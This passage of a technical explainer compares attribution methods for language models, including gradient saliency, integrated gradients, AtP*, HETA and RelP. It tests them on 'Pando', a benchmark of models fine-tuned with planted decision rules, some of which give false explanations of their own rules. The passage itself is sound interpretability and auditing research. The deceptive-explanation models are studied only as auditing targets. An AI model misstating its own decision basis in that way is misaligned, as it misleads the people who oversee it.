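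A real edit moves the embedding in only one direction. If replacing "used" with "new" moved it by $(-3, -4)$, the predicted change in $\Delta$ would be $-25$. If the move were $(-4, 3)$, which is the same distance, the predicted change would be zero. The score is 5 in both cases because the norm doesn't depend on the embedding of the field's other value. The norm also discards the sign, so it can't show whether "used" counts for or against buying the car. GPT-5.1 has to infer that from the labelled examples.

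Summing over tokens creates a different problem because norms are never negative, so each extra token can only raise a field's score. Gemma's tokeniser gives every digit its own token, so a price like 37,259 takes at least five tokens, while "white" takes one. If every token in the description had the same score, price would still appear at least five times as important as colour.

### Gradient times input, integrated gradients and flat regions

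*Gradient times input* keeps the sign by taking the product of the embedding and its gradient:

$$e_t \cdot \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t}$$

The idea comes from linear models, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly its contribution to the output. In a neural network, the product of the gradient and the token's embedding only approximates how far $\Delta$ would fall if the embedding were set to zero.

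Both scores rely on the slope at one point, and that slope can be zero even when the input matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, yet moving $x$ back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this *saturation*. A car model might saturate if the word "used" already made the probability of a yes so high that slightly weaker evidence would not change it.

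Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the slopes along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For input coordinate $i$,

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

Gradient saliency uses only the slope at the end of this path, where $\alpha = 1$, as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half.

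| Method | Calculation at $x = 2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | $\lvert f'(2) \rvert$ | 0 |
| Gradient times input | $2 \times f'(2)$ | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | $(2 - 0) \times \frac{1}{2}$ | 1 |

Integrated gradients recover the full change because they satisfy *completeness*, meaning that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output on those inputs and its output on the baseline. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) also lists saturation as a failure of both simpler scores.

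Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but doesn't ensure that they are divided sensibly among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients credit $x_1$ with the entire output and $x_2$ with none, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight path. But lowering $x_2$ to 0 would also bring the output down to 0, so a search for decision-relevant inputs that relied on these scores would miss $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with a method from economics that gives each variable half the credit, and they call the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

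With language models, the extra computation doesn't reliably improve the results. Liu and colleagues tested methods by zeroing the 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Across six small models and two datasets, a plain gradient norm, taken on the correct token's logit, did better than integrated gradients in seven of the twelve combinations. On Gemma-3 1B and English prose, the average drop was 1.64 for the norm and 0.69 for integrated gradients. On Gemma-3 4B and German–English translation, integrated gradients did better, with a drop of 1.34 against 1.06 for the norm.

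Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, kept the tokens each method scored as important, hid the others, and measured how well the model's output was preserved. On one model, the gradient norm averaged 0.500, and gradient times input and integrated gradients both averaged 0.504, compared with 0.427 for random scores. On another, the gradient norm and gradient times input both averaged 0.467 and integrated gradients 0.458, compared with 0.365 for random scores. One possible reason for integrated gradients' uneven record is that the points between a zero vector and a word's embedding don't correspond to any word, so the gradients there may be a poor guide to how the model handles real text.

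### What the scores track in *Pando*

In the variance decomposition, whether a field is in the rule adds 0.190 to the explained variance of gradient saliency's scores. Field identity explains 0.053 and field value adds 0.020. Together, the three account for only about a quarter of the variance. The rest comes from differences between models and between cars. Some of this variation is unavoidable because a field in the rule isn't decisive for every car.

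Each field's AUC is at least 0.79. These AUCs use scores from single cars, so the ten-car averages that GPT-5.1 receives should separate relevant from irrelevant fields somewhat better. The table lists each field's AUC and its average score in models whose rules omit the field and in models whose rules include it.

| Field | AUC | Average score, not in rule | Average score, in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
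| Price | 0.82 | 45.6 | 211.0 |
| Horsepower | 0.81 | 36.3 | 127.0 |
| Year | 0.79 | 29.6 | 71.9 |
| Drivetrain | 0.84 | 23.8 | 59.5 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.86 | 20.1 | 175.9 |
| Interior | 0.88 | 14.9 | 50.7 |
| Condition | 0.91 | 14.8 | 34.5 |
| Brand | 0.89 | 14.7 | 41.9 |
| Seats | 0.81 | 13.7 | 54.8 |
| Colour | 0.93 | 8.4 | 25.8 |

Every field scores at least twice as high when the rule uses it, but baseline scores differ widely between fields. Colour has the highest AUC, yet it averages only 25.8 when relevant, while price averages 45.6 when irrelevant. Irrelevant horsepower and irrelevant year also average more than relevant colour. An investigator with a single model would therefore tend to rank price first.

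Token counts probably explain much of this. Zhong and colleagues don't argue this, but their numbers are consistent with it. Among the numeric fields, price usually has five digits, year four, horsepower three, miles per gallon two and seats one. When irrelevant, these fields score between 13.7 and 45.6, a ratio of more than three. Dividing each score by the number of digits narrows the range to between 7.4 and 13.7, a ratio of less than two. An irrelevant price then scores about 9 per digit, far below the 25.8 for a relevant colour. Averaging over a field's tokens instead of summing might therefore be an easy improvement, though it would dilute the signal when a rule depends mainly on a price's first digit.

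The 0.053 for field identity understates the problem, because it covers only the two-valued fields, whose irrelevant scores go no higher than 23.8.

Another reason irrelevant fields score well above zero is that the gradient measures changes in $\Delta$, but the decision depends only on whether $\Delta$ is positive. If a higher price lowers $\Delta$ from 6 to 5, the answer is still yes. Price is not decision-relevant by definition in that case, but its gradient is not zero.

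Despite these flaws, the scores help GPT-5.1 name the right fields. Without explanations from the model, they raise precision by 15.6 points, to 84.6%, and recall by 10.2 points, to 69.5%.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Researchers knew about saturation and related failures long before *Pando*, from work on finding the important parts inside a network. The direct way to test a part is *activation patching*. Researchers run the model on a prompt $x$, replace the part's activation with its value on another prompt $x'$, and see how the output changes. Each part needs a separate run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

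*Attribution patching*, or AtP, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a part with activation $n$, the estimate is

$$\big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \Delta(x)}{\partial n}.$$

If the part is the embedding of "used" and the other prompt has "new" in its place, this predicts the effect of that one edit and keeps the direction and sign that gradient saliency discards. The prediction still depends on the slope at the original prompt, and Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which this slope can hide important parts.

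Attention weights are a frequent cause of error in gradient estimates. A softmax function turns a head's raw scores into weights between 0 and 1, and it is almost flat when a weight is near 0 or 1. If only one score varies, the softmax becomes a sigmoid curve. At a score of 8, the attention weight is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.0003. If a patch lowers the score by 10, the slope predicts that the weight will fall by 0.003, but it falls to 0.12, a drop more than 250 times as large. Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly and use slopes only for the rest of the network. Correcting all attention heads this way takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

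Slopes also fail when a part affects the output along several paths whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a part raises $\Delta$ by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the slopes overestimate the size of the indirect effect by just 2%, the estimated total is 0.002, and the part looks negligible. The second correction, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once for every layer, setting that layer's contribution to the gradient to zero each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Removing one path stops it from cancelling the others. The method with both corrections is called AtP\*.

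In an example on Pythia-12B, the attention correction produced most of the improvement. Kramár and colleagues still use the estimates to shortlist candidates, then check the top ones by actually patching them.

Both weaknesses could affect gradient saliency in *Pando*. Its planted rules work through changes in attention, so they might well depend on attention weights close to 0 or 1. Averaging over ten cars helps somewhat, because a field can stand out even if its slope is steep on only a few of them. RelP deals with such distortions in another way, by modifying the backward pass.

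### Explaining the whole prediction

Liu and colleagues keep the gradient norm but change the quantity whose gradient they take. Let $y$ be the model's final vector and $J_t$ the matrix of slopes of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. A *Jacobian Scope* picks a direction $v$ in the space of final vectors and gives each token the score $\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$. There are three versions:

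- Semantic Scope uses the output matrix's direction for one chosen word, so it measures sensitivity of that word's logit.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole probability distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, which controls how confident the prediction is.

Gradient saliency in *Pando* is nearly the same as Semantic Scope, except that its direction is the difference $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$.

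On the token-zeroing test, the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other. Choosing the best Scope separately for each combination slightly overstates this advantage. The gain over a plain gradient norm, measured as the additional drop in log-probability, was at most 0.03 on the two Llama models but between 0.14 and 0.21 on the two Qwen models.

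For a yes/no decision, Fisher Scope would change almost nothing. It takes its direction from the Fisher information matrix, $F = W^\top (\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top) W$, where $W$ is the output matrix and $p$ lists the word probabilities. If "yes" has probability $q$ and "no" has the remaining $1 - q$, the matrix reduces to

$$F = q(1-q)\,(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})^\top.$$

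The only direction left is $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$. Fisher Scope's scores are then gradient saliency's scores divided by a constant, so both methods rank the fields in the same order. Fisher Scope is more useful for open-ended text, where many next words are plausible and no single logit represents the prediction.

All three Scopes still treat the network as linear around the input, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so any of them can give a saturated input a score near zero.

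### Adding curvature

If the slope is zero, the *curvature* may not be. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0$, the gradient misses the input entirely, but the second derivative is 2. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use this to build a score from three quantities. For token $i$,

$$\text{score}_i = M_i \left( \tfrac{1}{2} S_i + \tfrac{1}{2} K_i \right).$$

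$M_i$ is the token's share of the information that attention carries to the position where the model makes its prediction. $S_i$ measures curvature using the *Hessian*, the matrix of all second derivatives. $K_i$ measures how much masking the token changes the predicted distribution. For a 100-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the full Hessian would have about 53 billion entries, so HETA estimates the curvature by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which doesn't require writing the matrix out.

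Adding curvature corrects for saturation less well than Pramanik and colleagues suggest. In the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, the second derivative at $x = 2$ is also zero. Their illustration is the smooth function $\log(1 + e^z)$, which is almost flat when $z$ is far below zero. At $z = -8$, its first and second derivatives are both about 0.0003. Raising $z$ by 10 increases the function by 2.13, but the increase predicted from slope and curvature together is 0.02, about a hundred times too small. The masking term $K_i$ avoids this problem because it is measured by changing the input.

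HETA's reported results are nonetheless much better than those of competing methods. One test joins a story passage to a science passage that contains the answer to a question, then subtracts the importance assigned to the story from the importance assigned to the science. On GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80, the best competitor 3.60 and integrated gradients −0.34. Pramanik and colleagues normalise each item's importance scores to add up to 1, so this difference could not exceed 1. The published scores must therefore be on a different scale and are mainly useful as a ranking. The comparison didn't include plain gradient saliency. Removing any of HETA's three components lowered its performance.

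They also used a pair of metrics called Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which randomly hide tokens with probabilities based on their importance scores. On one of these tests HETA reached 10.3, while no other method got above 2.05. Huang and Chan found that a method can do well on these metrics just by giving every token a high score, because it then keeps more of the text during the test. On film reviews, random importance scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while gradient saliency kept 21 words and got 0.087. After Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same share of the text, random scores did worse than gradient saliency on Soft-NS. Huang and Chan didn't test HETA, so it is unknown how much of its lead would remain after rescaling. HETA also uses more time and memory than a single backward pass.

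### When the output jumps

Using slopes or curvature means assuming that the output changes smoothly, which isn't always true in a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer in these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. A slight change in the input can make the router switch experts, which makes the output jump.

Suppose a router sends $x$ to an expert that always outputs 1 when $x$ is below 0.5, and to an expert that always outputs 3 when $x$ is above 0.5. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ raises the output by 2, but the gradient is zero on both sides of the switch. Integrated gradients also give zero. Their completeness guarantee doesn't apply because the function is discontinuous at 0.5.

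Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much these jumps matter in Qwen3.6, which uses eight of 256 experts per layer, and Gemma4, which uses eight of 128. On 158 multiple-choice questions, they replaced experts in one to three layers and tried to predict how the gap between two answers' logits would change. Their main baseline came from *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), by Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang, which improves attribution patching by accounting for curvature and taking several steps along the path from the old activation to the new one.

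Increasing the number of steps from five to twenty left the average error on Qwen3.6 at 0.057 and lowered it on Gemma4 only from 0.115 to 0.113. Xu and colleagues explain this with a proof that, as the steps get finer, the estimate approaches the sum of the smooth changes and never includes the jumps. They then reran the edited models on 24 of the questions while forcing later layers to keep their original experts. The five-step baseline's error fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 on Qwen3.6 and from 0.122 to 0.001 on Gemma4. The edits still had more than 90% of their usual effect, so the error didn't fall merely because there was less to predict.

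Their own predictor adds an estimate of the switching to a second-order prediction:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{\Delta}_{\text{smooth}} + S_{\text{natural}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

Both $S$ terms come from a simplified model of the network built from one ordinary run. $S_{\text{natural}}$ lets later routers choose new experts, and $S_{\text{fixed}}$ doesn't, so the difference estimates the effect of the new choices. The method's error was 60% to 63% lower than the five-step baseline's on Qwen3.6 and 22% to 47% lower on Gemma4. Of the five most influential combinations of edits for each question, it recovered 79.2% on Qwen3.6, up from 63.3%, and 83.3% on Gemma4, up from 78.3%, though the Gemma4 gain could be due to chance.

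The study scores replacements of experts, not words in the prompt, so it doesn't show which facts controlled an answer. But changing "used" to "new" can change which experts a router selects, just as replacing an expert can, and gradient saliency would miss that part of the effect. *Pando* could not have detected this problem because Gemma-2-2B has no experts to switch between. The new predictor is not yet a practical replacement, since it takes more compute than making the edits and running the model.

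## Relevance propagation: gradients with a modified backward pass

Integrated gradients and AtP\* use extra computation to deal with misleading slopes. RelP, the most accurate white-box method in *Pando*, needs no more computation than a plain gradient. It changes the backward pass so that certain steps in the network send back a different slope from the true one. The changes come from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to show which pixels an image classifier relied on.

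### Dividing up the output

LRP divides the model's output, such as the logit difference $\Delta$, among the inputs. It works backwards through the network, splitting each unit's share, called its *relevance*, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. The central requirement is *conservation*, which means that no layer may add or lose relevance, so the inputs' scores add up to the output. Integrated gradients meet a similar requirement, completeness, but only for the network as a whole.

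Suppose a unit computes $y = 2a + 3b$, with $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, so that $y = 11$. LRP gives 8 to $a$ and 3 to $b$. Gradient times input gives the same result, because the slopes are 2 and 3. The two methods agree on any linear calculation of this kind, so LRP needs special rules only for the nonlinear steps. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified normalisation and attention as the main steps in a transformer where gradient times input breaks conservation.

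### Freezing the normalisation

Layer normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size. A simplified version divides by the vector's length, so the first output is $y_1 = x_1 / \lVert x \rVert$. For $x = (3, 4)$ the length is 5 and $y_1$ is 0.6. The true slopes are

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{5} - \frac{3^2}{5^3} = 0.128, \qquad \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_2} = -\frac{3 \times 4}{5^3} = -0.096.$$

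Multiplying each slope by its input and adding the products gives $3 \times 0.128 - 4 \times 0.096 = 0$. The sum is zero because doubling both inputs would leave $y_1$ unchanged. It correctly describes that response, but it doesn't help divide 0.6 between the two inputs.

The *LN-rule* treats the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. With the length held constant at 5, $y_1$ is $x_1/5$, so its slopes with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.2 and 0. The sum is $3 \times 0.2 + 4 \times 0 = 0.6$, which equals the output.

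Real layer normalisation also subtracts the mean and adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient times input then keeps only a fraction $\epsilon / (\epsilon + \text{Var}[x])$ of the relevance. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, this is about 1 in 100,000. A transformer normalises its final vector just before the output matrix, so the contributions to $\Delta$ that gradient times input assigns to all the earlier steps cancel almost exactly, however strongly the model favours one answer.

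### Activations, gates and attention

The MLPs contain nonlinear functions called *activation functions*. A common one, GELU, multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $x$. At about $x = -0.75$, GELU reaches its lowest value, $-0.17$, and its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient would assign the input no importance even though the output isn't zero. The *Identity-rule* freezes $\Phi(x)$ at its current value, 0.23. The slope is then 0.23, and multiplying it by the input gives GELU's output, $-0.17$. GELU's average slope between 0 and $x$ is also 0.23, so for this one function the rule gives the same answer as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, without the extra steps.

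In many recent models, including Gemma, each MLP also contains *gates*, which multiply two numbers that both depend on the same input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The gradient is 3 for the first number and 2 for the second, so gradient times input gives $2 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 = 12$. The *Half-rule* halves both gradients, which restores the total to 6. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that without this rule, relevance doubles each time it passes through a gated MLP. A path through all 26 MLPs of Gemma-2-2B would count $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, times too much.

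Attention adds up vectors from earlier positions (the *values*), each multiplied by an attention weight. The tokens affect both the values and the weights, and correlations between the two break conservation. The *AH-rule* (for "attention head") freezes the weights, so relevance flows back only through the values. Arora and colleagues prove that freezing the normalisation, activation functions and attention weights and halving the gates ensures completeness.

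With attention frozen, the word "used" would receive no credit if it affected the answer only by directing the model's attention to the price. This could matter in *Pando*, where training changed both the value matrices and the query matrices, which help direct attention.

In code, the freezing rules just mark a number as constant before an ordinary backward pass.

### From attribution patching to RelP

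Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined these rules with attribution patching. They kept its formula for estimating the effect of swapping in an activation $n$ from another prompt $x'$, but replaced the gradient with $\rho_n(x)$, the *propagation coefficient* from the modified backward pass:

$$\big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \rho_n(x).$$

The number of passes through the network stays the same.

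*Pando* uses the modified backward pass without a second prompt. For each token, Zhong and colleagues take the length of the coefficient vector at the token's embedding, $s_t = \lVert \rho_t \rVert_2$. They turn these lengths into field scores the same way they do for gradient saliency, so any difference between the two methods' results comes from the modified backward-pass rules.

This way of scoring doesn't satisfy conservation. Lengths are never negative and ignore the embedding itself, so the scores don't add up to $\Delta$, and the main theoretical argument for LRP doesn't apply to them directly. The rules still change which inputs score highly. In the normalisation example, the second input has a slope of $-0.096$ under the ordinary gradient and 0 under the LN-rule.

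### Agreement with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on *indirect-object identification*. A typical prompt is "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". They used eight models and 100 pairs of prompts, with the two people's roles swapped in the second prompt of each pair. They compared the estimated effects with those they measured by activation patching. The table gives the correlation between the two for attribution patching (AtP) and RelP, rounded to two decimals, where 1 is perfect agreement.

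| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
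| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RelP agrees better with activation patching than attribution patching does in 23 of the 24 comparisons. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching has a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, while RelP reaches 0.956. The gains for attention outputs are mostly small, because attribution patching already does well there in six of the eight models, and on GPT-2 Small RelP does slightly worse. The researchers didn't apply the AH-rule in these tests, so the results don't show whether freezing attention helps.

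On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP never gets above 0.62. It may therefore be less reliable on large models than the headline result suggests, but one model isn't enough evidence to be sure.

For Gemma2-2B, the family and size that *Pando* uses, nearly all of the improvement is in the residual stream. This is encouraging for *Pando* because a token's residual stream starts as its embedding. But the result comes from a single task with very regular sentences.

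### What the scores track in *Pando*

In the variance decomposition, whether a field is in the rule adds 0.555 to the explained variance of RelP's scores, compared with 0.190 for gradient saliency. Field identity explains 0.034 and field value adds 0.019. The averages for individual fields show the same pattern.

| Field | AUC | Average score, not in rule | Average score, in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
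| Price | 0.86 | 7.3 | 15.7 |
| Year | 0.81 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| Horsepower | 0.83 | 6.9 | 15.7 |
| Drivetrain | 0.91 | 3.9 | 14.0 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.91 | 3.4 | 18.1 |
| Brand | 0.94 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Interior | 0.94 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Seats | 0.82 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Condition | 0.98 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Colour | 0.98 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

The lowest average for a relevant field is 7.7 (seats) and the highest for an irrelevant field is 7.3 (price), so a single cut-off could separate all ten relevant averages from all ten irrelevant ones. No cut-off can do this with gradient saliency, because price averages more when it is irrelevant than colour does when it is relevant.

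RelP's scores are between 1.6 times (year) and 5.6 times (colour) higher when a field is in the rule, a wider range than the three to five times that Zhong and colleagues describe. For all five numeric fields, gradient saliency rises by a larger factor than RelP does. RelP's advantage is that its scores are more even across fields. Its averages for relevant fields range from 7.7 to 18.1, compared with 25.8 to 211 for gradient saliency.

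RelP also helps less with numeric fields than with two-valued ones. Its AUC is higher than gradient saliency's by 0.01 to 0.05 for each numeric field and by 0.05 to 0.07 for each two-valued field. The variance decomposition covers only the two-valued fields, so the gap between 0.555 and 0.190 probably overstates RelP's advantage across all ten fields.

Scores for single cars are much less clear than the averages. For the used BMW, in the model that buys only used cars, condition scores 7.85 and price 6.82. Condition decides the purchase, but it scores only 15% higher than price, which the rule ignores.

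RelP doesn't always rank fuel economy first for the model that decides on fuel economy alone. For two cars that the model rejected, fuel economy scored 43.1 and 29.6, far above every other field. For one car that it accepted, fuel economy came fourth, with a score of 2.5, and for another it wasn't among the top four. A low RelP score on a single input is therefore weak evidence that a field didn't matter. Averaged over all ten cars, fuel economy scored 20.7, about twice as much as horsepower, the runner-up.

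### Self-repair and GIM

Sometimes disturbing a part of a network that contributes to the output has little effect because other parts compensate, which is called *self-repair*. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) describes a form of it inside attention. Suppose attention gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If an intervention removes the first position, the softmax shifts its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if the intervention removes both positions.

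The gradient misses these positions too. With $a_j$ for the raw attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ for its weight, and $g_j$ for the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the raw score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k \Big).$$

For the first position, this is $0.5 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. The terms in brackets nearly cancel whenever all the positions that receive attention would contribute about equally.

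The car rule "yes if the car is used or white" has a similar structure. For a used white car, changing either fact alone leaves the answer at yes. Edin and colleagues argue that both causes deserve credit in such cases, and compare them to two soldiers who fire fatal shots at the same moment. This seems right for recovering a rule, since either fact alone makes the answer yes for other cars. Crediting both is more debatable if the goal is to find which single change would have altered this decision.

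Their method, *gradient interaction modifications* (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass. It freezes the normalisation, divides gradients by two at multiplications, and recomputes the attention weights at a higher *temperature*, which spreads them more evenly. If the raw scores were 4, 4 and 0, doubling the temperature would raise the third weight from 0.009 to 0.063, so the cancellation would be less complete and the slope for the first position would be several times larger. Unlike the AH-rule, GIM lets relevance reach the queries and keys that set the attention weights.

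The researchers tested GIM on seven models and six datasets by deleting tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measuring the average share of the output lost. For Gemma-2 2B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the share was 0.09 for gradient times input, 0.51 for integrated gradients and 0.59 for GIM. GIM did best in most comparisons, but AttnLRP, a related LRP method, beat it in several.

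Most of GIM's improvement seems to come from changes it shares with RelP. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, gradient times input scored 0.03 with Gemma-2 2B. Freezing the normalisation and dividing the gradients raised this to 0.39. Adjusting the temperature added only 0.03, even though the researchers chose the temperature using this model and dataset. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the temperature adjustment lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.51. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that correcting self-repair is what improves their scores. *Pando* didn't include GIM, so nobody knows whether GIM would find more of the planted fields than RelP does.

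### How much an automated search added

Claude Code's search on *Pando* gives some idea of how much room for improvement RelP leaves. The starting agent scored 78.0%. Within five minutes, Claude Code switched the agent from plain gradients to RelP, which added 0.8 points. After nearly four hours, and after the researchers encouraged it to try something more radical, Claude Code wrote a program that checks simple one-field rules against the ten examples. That version was the first to beat RelP on its own.

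Later gains came from prompts that told GPT-5.1 to start with one or two fields and to check its rule against every example. When the researchers encouraged Claude Code to try more fundamental ideas, it spent four and a half hours on other kinds of readout, all of which lowered the accuracy.

Small steps in this search are hard to interpret. On a quick test with four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another, so Claude Code moved to tests with 40 models. It also developed its agent on car models without explanations, so the other models are a fairer test.

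| Models | Accuracy, RelP | Accuracy, final agent | Field F1, RelP | Field F1, final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 80.7 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 85.0 |
| Film and policy | 79.2 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| False explanations | 78.7 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 |

The improvement carried over, but the confidence intervals for accuracy overlap in every row. Part of the remaining difficulty is in using the scores. For the model that bases its decision on colour, horsepower and drivetrain, RelP gave those three fields the highest averages, with drivetrain at 14.2, horsepower at 12.4 and colour at 7.7. Year was next at 6.3. GPT-5.1 still left horsepower out of its rule, apparently because a simpler rule explained most of the examples.

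### Does a modified pass still describe the model?

RelP's scores are gradients of a modified network, which Arora and colleagues call the *replacement model*. It gives the same output as the original model on the given input but responds differently when that input changes. This is a serious objection to RelP, because an input is by definition decision-relevant only if changing it affects the decision.

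Earlier work on image classifiers gives this concern some support. If a method describes a trained network, its results should change when researchers replace the network's parameters with random numbers. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) found that several methods with modified backward passes, including LRP, failed this test. As these methods passed relevance back from the output towards the input, they lost information about the later layers.

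*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) examined an LRP rule that gives relevance only to units with positive contributions. Adding a linear layer that left the classifier's function unchanged could shift nearly all the relevance to image regions with no connection to the output.

RelP doesn't use that rule. In the tests by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, linear layers kept their ordinary gradients, so an extra linear layer of this kind would make no difference. But RelP's other rules also depend on how a network carries out a calculation. If a network multiplies 0.5 by 6 to get 3, and the 0.5 is an attention weight, the AH-rule gives all 3 units of relevance to the 6. If the same multiplication happens in a gated MLP, the Half-rule gives 1.5 units to each number. Neither split is uniquely correct, so we have to judge the rules by how well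 their scores predict what the original network does.

*Pando* provides a test similar to the one with random parameters. Its car models share all their weights except for the small corrections that encode their rules. RelP's AUCs on these models range from 0.81 to 0.98. They would be close to 0.5 if RelP were insensitive to what a model had learned, since a given car would then get nearly the same scores from every model.

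Interventions on the original networks also support RelP. Arora and colleagues used RelP to rank the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their importance for subject-verb agreement. They then ran the original model with only the top-ranked neurons left unchanged and the rest of the MLP neurons fixed at their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, and took ten backward passes where RelP took one.

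The advantage is smaller for coarser parts of a network. On a benchmark for identifying which attention heads and MLPs carry out a task, RelP and a version of attribution patching that uses ordinary gradients both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random choices.

Even when RelP does well on such tests, another reasonable method may rank a model's parts differently. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used RelP and a form of integrated gradients to score the attention heads and MLPs of five models on six tasks. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores averaged only 0.36. The parts that both methods selected for a task made up 23% of those that either selected. By the same measure, the sets that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks overlapped more, by 56%. For most tasks, disabling the parts that either method had selected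 hurt accuracy more than disabling a random set of the same size, so both methods can find parts that the model needs while disagreeing about most of them.

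## The logit lens and residual-token similarity

The logit lens and residual-token similarity take the residual stream at one point in the network and list the words it most resembles, whereas gradient methods work back from the answer to the words in the prompt. People can read the list directly, which has made the logit lens one of the most popular interpretability tools. In *Pando*, neither readout improved on the examples alone.

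### How the lens works

A transformer normally applies its output matrix once, after the last layer. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied it to GPT-2's residual stream after every layer and found that the resulting predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. This amounts to skipping the rest of the network. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to it and $W_U$ is the output matrix, the model's real logits are

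$$W_U \, \text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big),$$

and the logit lens sets all the remaining additions to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The result is a score for every word in the vocabulary. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, describes these scores as the prediction the model would make if it produced its output at that layer.

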